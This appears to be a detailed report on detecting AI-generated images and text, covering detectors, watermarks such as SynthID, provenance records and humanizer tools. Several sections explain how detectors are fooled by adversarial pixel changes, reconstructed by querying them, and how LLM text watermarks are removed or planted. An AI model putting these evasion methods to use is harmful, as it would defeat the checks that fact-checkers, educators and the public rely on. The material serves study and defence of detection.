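| Detector | Balanced accuracy, older benchmarks | Balanced accuracy, circulating images | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
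| OmniAID | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | not tested | 77.1% | 57.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | not tested | 79.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

As with the diagrams, the detectors' main problem was missing fakes. PE-518 wrongly flagged only 11 of the 638 photographs but missed more than three quarters of the AI images. A different threshold would not fix this, because the AUC also fell for all ten detectors, by between 7 and 45 percentage points. PROBE was not among the ten, but B-Free came closest to it in Cao and colleagues' tests, averaging 89.3%.

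Some of the fakes were hard to detect because most of the picture was a real photograph. In one case, somebody had submitted a picture of a shop front, with two parked vehicles edited out, as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems, and none of them accepted the original as real and rejected the edited version. For 17 of the 20 such pairs, most of the systems accepted both versions.

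This collection contains only fakes that were realistic or important enough for somebody to document, so it doesn't show what share of all AI images a detector would catch. But these are the fakes that journalists and investigators most need to detect, so the results are more relevant to them than an average over millions of generated pictures.

The general-purpose models did better partly because they used information outside the pixels. For a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi-K3 cited irregular letters and flames, and also the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rejected a post about a train because of a visible watermark from Sora, a video generator. When the researchers cropped the watermark out, the model accepted the picture as news footage.

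The share of fakes that the general-purpose models caught fell by an average of 45 percentage points on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. Some models may also have seen the images or reports about them during training. The general-purpose models' lead therefore comes partly from their ability to check facts, which helps against a false claim about a famous place but not a fake picture of an unknown street.

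### What people can see

People also rely on the content of a picture, and their advantage over guessing has shrunk. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI, that US adults correctly identified images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images* that more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements in an online quiz run by Microsoft and were right 62% of the time.

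These averages depend heavily on which images the researchers chose. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* describes a Northwestern University experiment in which people first judged a set of AI images with the less convincing ones removed. They were much more accurate on a second, unfiltered set made from the same prompts. Forgers can also generate many images and publish only the most convincing.

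Livernoche and colleagues showed each of 100 people 12 real photographs and 12 synthetic images. Participants recognised 88% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as synthetic, but only 49% of those from Google's Imagen 3. The second figure is somewhat better than random guessing, although the researchers compare it to that. Participants wrongly called 28% of the real photographs synthetic, so if they had seen no difference, they would have flagged about the same share of the Imagen images.

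The detector that Livernoche and colleagues trained on these generators classified every image in the survey correctly. Developers have a strong reason to correct visible mistakes, such as extra fingers, but little reason to remove patterns that nobody can see. A detector can therefore do well on images that fool most people, as long as it was trained on images from the same generator.

Detection can also help make pictures more convincing. In *GenShield*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a single model that describes the visible flaws in an AI image, repairs them and checks the result, repeating this until it finds none. Such repairs remove the evidence that people rely on, but not necessarily the traces in the frequency spectrum, and the repairing model may add traces of its own.

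### Deliberate evasion

A forger who knows a detector's weights can do far more damage than compression, because tiny changes add up over many pixels. Suppose a detector gives each of a million pixel values a weight of +0.0001 or −0.0001. Changing every value by one brightness level in the right direction lowers the score by 100, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by only 0.1. Neural networks are more complicated, but a forger with a copy of the network can calculate which direction helps for each pixel.

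Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid attacked the detector CNNSpot in 2020, when it had an AUC of about 0.95. Changing only the least significant bits of the pixel values brought the AUC almost to zero, so the detector rated nearly every synthetic image as more likely to be real than the actual photographs. They also attacked it without access to the network, by training their own detector and altering images to fool that one. Many of these images also fooled CNNSpot, and its AUC fell well below 0.5.

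Newer detectors can also be fooled by deliberately altered images. For *RAID*, a 2025 robustness study, Eddoubi and colleagues altered synthetic images to fool several detectors at once. The images often fooled other detectors that the team hadn't used in making the alterations. Keeping a detector secret therefore offers only limited protection, even if forgers can't test images against it.

Work by Cao and colleagues suggests that such attacks carry over to other detectors because the detectors share weaknesses. When the team adjusted a generator to fool three different detectors in turn, the three resulting sets of images largely overlapped in the features that one of the detectors measured.

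A forger with a copy of a detector could use the first half of PROBE to adjust a generator against it, and skip the second half, in which the researchers retrain the detector. Cao and colleagues ran the whole cycle three times with a smaller detector. The first round raised its average balanced accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, and the next two added 1.3 and 0.7. These gains are for images from ordinary generators, so they don't show whether the retrained detector would withstand a generator adjusted against it again.

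None of the detectors in these studies meets the standard of a durable win. With retraining, they can keep up reasonably well with generators whose developers only want good pictures. But when someone studies a detector and adapts to its latest version, even very small changes to an image can be enough to fool it.

### Is the contest winnable?

Touradj Ebrahimi, who heads a signal processing laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, began working on deepfakes by making generators and detectors compete. In EPFL's *Deepfake Arms Race* (2021), he compares the contest to cat and mouse, with the defenders as the mice, and concludes that it is "not winnable beyond the short term". His colleague Sabine Süsstrunk agrees that detection is only a short-term solution. Both favour provenance records, which state where an image came from, instead of relying on detectors to infer it from the pixels.

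Forensic practitioners such as Farid aim to make forgery harder, and don't expect one detector to stop every forger. An examiner can look for a camera's fingerprint, signs of repeated compression, impossible shadows and traces of a generator, and can also check the file's history and the claim that comes with the picture. Passing all these checks takes a forger more time and skill, which puts convincing fakes out of reach of many people who could otherwise make them with a text prompt.

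The benefit of combining detectors depends on how different they are. If three detectors each missed half of all forgeries, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one forgery in eight would pass all three. Detectors that tend to miss the same forgeries provide much less protection. On 96 of the 600 AI images in Yu and colleagues' collection, at least three quarters of the systems of every type, including the general-purpose models, were wrong.

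Combining different types of detector recovered some of the misses. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 AI images that Gemini-3.8-Flash had missed, so flagging every image that either of them rejected would raise the share of AI images caught from 60% to 73%. But the false-alarm rate would rise from 1.6% to between 3.1% and 4.7%, which is too high for screening millions of mostly genuine pictures. Only 35 of the 80 possible pairs of a visual detector and a general-purpose model had a higher balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

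An examiner with a few disputed pictures can follow up a false alarm with other tests and test a picture again once researchers have trained a detector on its generator. A court can often accept that delay, but a platform that has to decide before a picture spreads usually can't.

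## Does a secret mark added at creation give the detector a lasting advantage?

Detectors of AI-generated images look for traces that generators leave by accident. A watermark is a signal that the generator's developer adds on purpose and that anyone with the secret key can later detect. The developer therefore helps with detection, and the opponent is a person who wants to remove the mark from a synthetic image or plant it on a genuine one.

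Unlike Alice, the developer doesn't have to hide that the mark exists. Barni and colleagues point out that people often advertise their watermarks, which carry little data but usually have to survive changes to the file.

### A faint pattern in many pixels

Some early watermarks overwrote the least significant bits of a picture, so almost any processing destroyed them. Spread-spectrum watermarking, which borrows from military radio systems that resist jamming, spreads each bit over many pixels:

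marked picture = picture + b × w

Here b is the bit, either +1 or −1, and w is a secret pattern with one small number for each pixel.

Suppose the key generates a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and the developer adds it to a picture of one million pixels. Each pixel changes by a single brightness level. To look for the mark, the detector subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each remaining value y by the pattern's value at that position and adds up the results:

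score = y₁w₁ + y₂w₂ + … + yₙwₙ

The mark adds 1 to this sum at every pixel, because (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) are both 1. The picture's content adds positive and negative amounts at random, which mostly cancel. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50, the content typically contributes 50 × √n.

| Pixels | Contribution of the mark | Typical contribution of the picture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
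| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 20 |
| 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 100,000 | 40 |

The square root law rests on the same arithmetic. Alice has to change a smaller share of the pixels as her pictures get larger, but the developer can keep the pattern at full strength, so every extra pixel makes the pattern easier to detect.

An attacker without the key can barely weaken the mark by adding random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels, added to every pixel, visibly damages the picture but lowers the ratio only from 20 to 19.6. An attacker who knows the pattern can subtract it, which removes the mark completely and changes each pixel by one level.

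Shifting the picture by one pixel also defeats this simple detector, because it then compares each pixel with the wrong part of the pattern. Practical systems therefore need a way to realign cropped or resized pictures.

In this scheme the picture's content acts as noise, but the developer knows that content when adding the mark, and later methods use this knowledge. Suppose a secret weighted average of the pixels is 37. To store a 0, the developer adjusts the picture until the average reaches the nearest even multiple of 10, 40 (4 × 10). To store a 1, the developer moves it to the nearest odd multiple, 30 (3 × 10). The detector rounds the average to the nearest multiple of 10 and checks whether that multiple is even or odd. The original content no longer interferes, and the bit survives any change to the average smaller than 5.

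### Marks that neural networks add

The most widely used image watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one neural network adds the mark to a finished picture and another detects it. Engineers train the networks on pictures altered in many ways so that the mark survives everyday editing.

The team tested SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The table shows the share of marked pictures that SynthID-O and three other systems each detected.

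| System | All edits | Geometric edits | Combined edits at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.98% | 98.1% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 84.3% | 56.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 25.5% | 27.5% |

For comparison, very light JPEG compression ruined Effort, a detector that needs no mark, when its training data included no compressed images. But this tested robustness to common processing, with nobody trying to defeat the detector. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

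They also propose a way to set the threshold without assuming that scores follow a particular curve. The detector compares a suspect picture with a reference set of unmarked ones:

p = (1 + unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (1 + all unmarked pictures)

If the suspect picture scores higher than all 9,999 unmarked pictures, p is 0.0001. A tool that reports a mark only when p is 0.001 or less has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. This limit assumes that the unmarked pictures resemble the ones people submit. If they don't, the rate can be higher.

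### Marking text without changing its statistics

A developer can mark a language model's text by controlling the random numbers that select each word, rather than by adjusting pixels as in an image. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir did this in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2024). Their method is closely related to Discop, in which Alice and Bob generate the same random numbers from a shared key.

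The method writes each token as a string of binary digits and chooses the digits one at a time. The model gives a probability p that the next digit is 1, and the program writes a 1 if r, a number between 0 and 1, is at most p. The developer generates r from a secret key. To anyone without the key, r looks random, and each digit appears as often as it would without a watermark.

The detector uses the key to recompute every r, then checks whether the digits follow these numbers. Each digit scores

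ln(1/r) if it is 1

ln(1/(1 − r)) if it is 0

In text written without the key, the digits have nothing to do with r, and the average score is 1. In marked text, small values of r tend to go with 1s and large values with 0s, which raises the average to

1 + p ln(1/p) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − p))

When both digits are equally likely, the average score per digit in marked text is about 1.69. A hundred such digits score about 169 in marked text and 100 in unmarked text, and chance typically shifts the unmarked total by only 10. If the model is 99% sure of each digit, the marked total is about 106, which is too close to 100 to tell apart. The detector would then need some 15,000 digits to be as certain as it was with 100 equally likely ones. A watermark, like a hidden message, depends on the randomness in the model's choices.

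If the program reused the same random numbers, the same prompt would always get the same reply, and users would notice. The program therefore writes the opening of each reply with fresh random numbers. Once the opening is varied enough that it almost certainly won't recur, the program combines it with the key to generate the numbers for the rest. The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries every possible place.

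*Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) formally defines a watermark as undetectable if no attacker with realistic computing time can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved the same kind of guarantee for steganography, where it protects Alice from the warden. In watermarking, it protects the detector, because an attacker can't study a mark they can't find, or tell whether an edit has removed it. It also means the watermark doesn't noticeably lower the quality of the text. But anyone who rewords the whole text can still destroy the mark.

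### What a public detector reveals

An attacker who can submit files to the detector learns whether an edit has removed the mark. With enough submissions, the attacker can also reconstruct a simple detector.

Take the linear detector from the first section, with weights of 3 and 4 and a threshold of 20. The attacker knows none of these numbers but has used the detector's verdicts to find two points on its decision boundary, (4, 2) and (0, 5). At every such point, the weighted sum equals the threshold. If a and b are the two weights divided by the threshold, then

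4a + 2b = 1

5b = 1

The solution is a = 0.15 and b = 0.2, a ratio of 3 to 4. The attacker now knows the most efficient direction to change an object and how far to go. With n weights there are n unknowns, so about n boundary points are enough. Researchers call this a sensitivity attack because it measures how sensitive the verdict is to each part of the object.

The number of submissions the attacker needs depends on n. If each boundary point takes 20 submissions, attacking a detector with one million weights takes 20 million, or about 231 days at one per second. If the detector first reduces every picture to 1,000 numbers, and the attacker knows how, the attack takes 20,000 submissions, or less than six hours. Neural detectors have curved boundaries, so the same procedure finds a good direction only near one particular picture, but that may be all the attacker needs.

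Barni and colleagues report that researchers recognised this danger when companies wanted to use watermarks for copy control, which gives every user access to a detector. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries the detector accepts per second. This slows a single attacker, but an attacker with many accounts can spread the queries among them.

Attackers can also learn from marked pictures without using the detector. If a developer added the same pattern of +1s and −1s to every picture, averaging 10,000 unrelated pictures would reduce the variation in their content from 50 levels to 0.5, and the pattern would stand out. SynthID's designers therefore make the mark depend on the picture's content. They can also leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked, since a blank background would barely hide a pattern.

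Another approach is a watermark that anyone can check. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) and *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) build on digital signatures, which require a private key to create but only a public key to verify. Publishing the public key doesn't let anyone forge a mark, but it still lets an attacker edit a text until the mark disappears.

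### Removing a mark without the key

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) presents a more general attack that needs neither the key nor access to the detector. It assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still good and can make small random changes that often preserve its quality. For text, a weaker language model might rewrite one sentence at a time while another model judges the result.

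The attacker changes the text, keeps the change if the quality is still acceptable, and repeats. After enough steps, the text resembles a random choice from all acceptable answers to the same prompt. Few of those answers carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would raise too many false alarms. If the detector flags 1% of unmarked answers, the attacker's final version escapes detection about 99% of the time.

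The argument also applies to images, and to any watermark that meets its assumptions. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) lists the formal conditions. One is that a series of small changes can turn any acceptable answer into any other without the quality ever falling too low. The attack gets harder as the attacker demands higher quality, and an attacker who aims for median quality has only about half the maximum chance of success.

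The theorem rules out a watermark that nobody can ever remove, but it doesn't show that removal is easy. A text may need many changes before it loses its connection with the original, and the judge's mistakes add up. If the judge wrongly accepts a damaging change in 1% of steps, 200 steps leave an average of two such changes in the text. A short proof or computer program may also have few acceptable versions, though such answers have little room for a watermark.

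Some pirates have had enough reason to attack the watermarks in live video. Distributors give each customer's stream a different watermark to trace leaks. Barni and colleagues report that pirates mixed several streams of the same broadcast to confuse the tracing, a tactic researchers had long considered an academic exercise. Distributors had to adopt codes that can still identify the sources of a mixture.

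If the developer publishes the detector or the program that adds the mark, attackers can remove the mark much more easily because they can calculate which changes to make. Someone who runs an open image model on their own computer may be able to switch off the marking step.

Like Alice, the developer can't revise files already in circulation. Gowal and colleagues note that a company can update its detector at any time, but the detector has to recognise every earlier version of the mark, including those with known weaknesses.

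### Planting a mark on a genuine picture

Some attackers want a real photograph to look synthetic, for example to discredit evidence of a crime. They could copy a fixed watermark onto it, much as they could copy a sensor fingerprint, though this is harder if the mark depends on the picture's content. Gowal and colleagues suggest also checking that a picture with a valid mark matches a stored description of something the generator produced. Storing a description of every picture takes a lot of space, and chance matches become more common as the database grows.

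An attacker may be able to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated without breaking the watermark. They could ask an AI editing tool for a trivial change to the photograph and receive a copy with a valid mark. According to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, Google told the British fact-checking charity that a SynthID mark can't show whether AI created a whole image or only modified an existing one. A detector that correctly finds the mark can therefore still mislead people about a mostly genuine photograph.

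### SynthID on the public Internet

Google announced SynthID in August 2023. By October 2025, it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, according to Gowal and colleagues. A year later, Google said it had marked more than 180 billion items, gen-ai.news reported in *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

Google opened its detection website to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site checks pictures, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with support for Apple to follow. Only selected testers had access before, so the launch also let many more people use the detector as an oracle.

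The mark has already exposed widely shared fakes. In July 2026, the fact-checking website Snopes found it in a picture of US Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a SynthID mark to show that a picture of the British home secretary was made with OpenAI tools. Detectors that look for accidental traces often miss fakes like these and can rarely identify which company's tool made them.

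Several reported failures involved Gemini, Google's chatbot, which also lets people check for the mark. In January, The Intercept (2026) tested an altered image that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs that somebody had manipulated the image with Google's AI, but in the third test it reported that the image was not made with Google's AI. In July, Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, described a similar problem at the fact-checking site Lead Stories, where Gemini appeared to mix up results for different files in the same chat. These errors may have come from the way the chatbot reported results and not from the watermark detector, but a person who relies on the answer has no easy way to tell.

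On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detection website had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

Five cases are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and a poster's denial doesn't prove that an image is untouched, since someone else could have edited it with AI before the politician received it. Still, a service of this size is likely to produce wrong results regularly. Google receives a million verification requests a day, according to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*. If 900,000 of those files were unmarked and the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the tool would wrongly flag 900 of them every day.

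### Signed records of origin

A provenance record describes a file's history without changing its pixels. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program records how it made or changed the file, calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs both with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, and if somebody changes even one pixel, the code no longer matches the file.

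Publishing the public key used to check these records is safe, because it doesn't help anyone forge a signature. An attacker could still try to steal a signing key, or take a picture of a fake on a screen with a camera that signs its photos. The signature shows who signed the file and is only indirect evidence that its content is true.

The record is far easier to remove than a watermark because it is attached to the file as metadata. Gowal and colleagues report that this metadata is often stripped by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose. For example, a website that resizes a picture and saves a new copy can drop the record, and everyone who later downloads that copy gets the picture without it.

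Watermarks and metadata can support each other. SynthID-O can store 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image, more than enough for an identification number. If the metadata is lost, a surviving watermark could point to a copy of the record in a database, a link that C2PA calls a soft binding. This restores records lost in ordinary processing, but an attacker who removes the watermark also breaks the link.

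### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that they are AI-generated or manipulated. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, explains that the article also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to label deepfakes.

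Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, this was the only extension to Article 50 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the European Union adopted on 29 June 2026.

The law should increase the share of AI content that carries a mark, particularly from large companies with European customers. It will have less effect on a forger who runs an open model at home, because no company is involved to mark the output. The law also cannot prevent someone from removing a mark later.

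### When the detector finds nothing

A watermark detector can recognise only content from generators that add the watermark, so it misses even crude pictures from any other generator. The detectors in the previous section at least look for traces in every image.

A missing mark is stronger evidence that a picture is real when more fakes normally carry a mark. Suppose half of 10,000 disputed pictures are fake, and the detector finds a mark in 60% of the fakes. It flags 3,000 pictures. Of the 7,000 without a detectable mark, 2,000 are fake, so a missing mark lowers the chance that a picture is fake from 50% to 29%.

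Forgers can change these odds by using generators that don't add a mark, or by removing the mark afterward. The detector might then find a mark in only 5% of fakes. Of the 9,750 unflagged pictures, 4,750 (49%) would be fake, so a missing mark would be almost no evidence that a picture is real.

The public may take a negative result as proof that a picture is real. iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026) calls Google's tool a trap that gives malicious people the best certificate of authenticity. A forger could exploit this by posting an unmarked fake with a screenshot of its negative result. The screenshot could be genuine, because the detector gives the same result for an ordinary photograph and for a fake from a generator that never adds a mark.

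## Has the detection of AI-written text fared differently?

Rewording a text destroys its watermark, and much AI-written text never had one. Teachers, editors and publishers therefore rely mostly on detectors that look for traces of AI in the wording. The best of these now recognise unedited chatbot output, even from new models, almost without error. They do much worse when somebody has rewritten the output to escape detection, and they often flag people who used AI only to polish their own work.

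### How much evidence a page contains

A 300-word essay has about 400 tokens, while a one-megapixel colour photograph has three million colour values. If the tokens and values were all independent, like coin tosses, the essay would need a bias of more than about 5 percentage points per token for a detector to recognise it, while the photograph would need only about 0.06 points per value. Words and pixels both depend on their neighbours, so these figures are only a rough guide. Text also has no sensor noise or compression history for a detector to examine.

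Replacing a word changes a text visibly, whereas a forger can shift a pixel by one brightness level without anyone seeing it. But readers don't know the original wording, so a program can rewrite every sentence, keep the meaning, and remove much of the evidence of AI authorship at once.

### Scoring probability and training on pairs

One method measures how probable a text is under a language model. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their output surprises another model less than most human writing does. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity:

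perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

Perplexity alone is a poor guide. A chatbot's story about an unusual subject can be surprising, and a careful person's report can be predictable. DetectGPT (2023) therefore compares a text with slightly reworded copies of itself:

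score = log p(text) − average log p(reworded copies)

A model's own wording is usually close to a peak of probability, so rewording makes it less likely, whereas rewording a human text can make it more or less likely. Suppose a machine-written paragraph has a log probability of −300 and its reworded copies average −330, while a human paragraph has −400 and its copies average −405. The score is the drop in log probability, which is 30 for the machine text and 5 for the human text, although the human text was less probable to begin with.

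Fast-DetectGPT replaces DetectGPT's reworded copies with a quicker calculation of what else the model might have written at each position. Binoculars measures how unpredictable the text is to a model, then divides that by how unpredictable one model's predictions for the same passage are to another model. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so it has less effect on their ratio.

The other method trains a neural network on human and machine texts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, a 2026 study of rules for reviewers, describes how the company Pangram does this.

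Pangram trains its detection network on human texts paired with closely matching ones from a language model, so the network can't separate the two by subject or length. It then looks for human texts that the network wrongly flags as machine-written, generates matching machine versions, and trains the network again.

### A poor start

In January 2023, two months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI released a classifier trained to detect AI-written text. It caught 26% of such texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to a note added to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

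Other early tools relied on perplexity and on how much sentences varied in length and structure. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, so these tools easily misclassified their work as machine-written. As a result, some universities stopped or restricted the use of detectors, according to *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报).

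### Better results on unedited text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open one on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, ranging from product reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set. The University of Chicago and a Google Cloud research programme funded the work, and Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest.

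With its threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 2.9% of the AI ones. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. The open detector, which OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output, flagged 95% of the human passages.

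Shorter texts were harder to detect. Among restaurant reviews of under 50 words written by Gemini, Pangram missed 7% and GPTZero missed 20%, even with thresholds chosen to suit the test.

Epoch AI ran a newer test with detector versions from June 2026, and its account names no sponsor. The test used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, either from a short prompt or from five passages by an author whose style they had to imitate.

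| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, short prompt | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Even if the 495 passages were independent, finding no false alarms among them would show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.6%. Pangram reports a much lower rate of 0.0041%, or about one English text in 24,000, but based on its own tests.

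Text detectors did far better on short prompts than image detectors did on unfamiliar generators. One likely reason is that chatbots share a style. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, a base version trained only to continue text and a version trained further to act as an assistant. Both continued opening sentences that people had written. Pangram gave the base version's text an average 98.8% probability of being human, and the assistant's text 17.1%. GPTZero's figures were 96.7% and 30.3%.

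The US National Science Foundation supported this research, and both detector companies provided free credits. The results suggest that the detectors mostly recognise the effects of assistant training, which developers could change for reasons unrelated to detection.

### Tools that rewrite text

Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one called StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most categories, and Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones.

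A different humanizer, Undetectable AI, also defeated Pangram. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published research abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite them or write new ones from the articles. They then ran Gemini's output through the humanizer. Pangram gave the University of Notre Dame team access to its detector. The table shows the share flagged for abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

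| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Original with AI-improved prose | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions after Undetectable AI | 1.5% | 4% |

In its own test in August 2025, by contrast, Pangram had reported catching 90.3% of text from Undetectable AI. By October 2026, detectors again seemed to do well against this tool. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, analysed a public leaderboard on which seven commercial detectors gave the tool's output an average 13% probability of being human. Detectors may therefore have lost and regained their lead within 14 months. But the tests used different kinds of text, and probably different versions and settings, so they can't show exactly how fast detectors recover.

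Retraining detectors on humanized text clearly helps. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), written by Pangram employees, reports that a detector retrained this way also recognised text from humanizers not used in its training, and withstood a rewriting model that the team had trained against it. GPTZero later reported catching 93.5% of text from more than a dozen paraphrasing tools, compared with 50.2% for Pangram. Each company's tests favour its own product, and neither result shows what happens after the humanizers' next update.

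The October leaderboard shows an uneven contest. Text from nine of its 11 humanizers was rated, on average, at least 60% likely to be human, and text from the most successful, WriteHuman, was rated 96% likely. Evasion can also damage the text. Wang and colleagues found that WriteHuman had changed or dropped a number or name in 11 of the 19 documents that contained numbers or names. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the abstracts they humanized kept their scientific meaning.

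Rewriting AI-written text does not always make it harder to detect. In tests reported in *Detecting the Machine* (2026), ChatGPT's answers became easier to detect after a small language model lightly rewrote them, apparently because the second model added patterns of its own.

Detectors that score how probable a text is under a language model have fared worst. Wang and colleagues had two 2026 models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite 38 passages from US government agencies in a stereotypical AI style. Two such detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, had AUCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so both usually scored the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite. The researchers ruled out line breaks as the cause but couldn't explain the result.

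### When a person and a model share the work

These rewrites raise a harder problem than evasion, because a person had supplied the content. The same is true of Karr and colleagues' light edits. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts after Gemini had improved the prose, although researchers had written them years before ChatGPT. Pangram correctly detected that a model had changed the wording, but a university can't determine from that whether a student did the thinking.

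Whether a detector flags AI-edited text depends on the kind of editing. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, had GPT-5.5 edit ten passages of about 100 words. Pangram flagged none after proofreading or light copy-editing, and none when AI had written no more than the final 20%. Karr and colleagues had instead asked for better prose that sounded more human, which allows much larger changes. Ten passages are too few to establish a low error rate.

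A percentage can seem more precise than it is. Pangram normally divides a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and reports the share of the text in windows it flags. If a paper has ten equal windows and a model heavily edited part of each, the score could be 100% even though a person wrote most of the sentences. Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, wrote an article herself, used AI only to polish it, then edited it again. An older version of Pangram scored it 100% AI and a newer one 96%, according to 科技日报, which cites a test by the journal Nature.

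Some detectors have a "mixed" label, but it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use raised the false-alarm rate about tenfold.

### Estimating a share and accusing a writer

Text detectors have only a temporary lead. The best commercial ones catch a high proportion of chatbot answers submitted unchanged and raise few false alarms, but they need regular retraining to keep their lead. When people use humanizers, neither side has kept the advantage, and open detectors that score text by its probability have fallen behind.

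That lead is already useful for estimating how common AI writing is, because known error rates can be corrected for:

share written by AI = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

Pangram gave 28% of about 970 position papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 a score of 100%, up from 8% the year before. None of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022 scored even 50%. If Pangram catches 90% of AI-written papers, the estimated share of AI-written papers, corrected for detection errors, is 31% with no false alarms and 30% with a 2% false-alarm rate. A 2% false-alarm rate therefore barely changes the estimate, but with 680 human-written papers it would mean about 14 false accusations.

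Population estimates are more sensitive to evasion and to what counts as AI writing. When NeurIPS reduced the windows to about 100 words, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 43% to 13%. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human-written. This disagreement changes an estimate by about a fifth, but it could decide the outcome of a case against an individual journalist.

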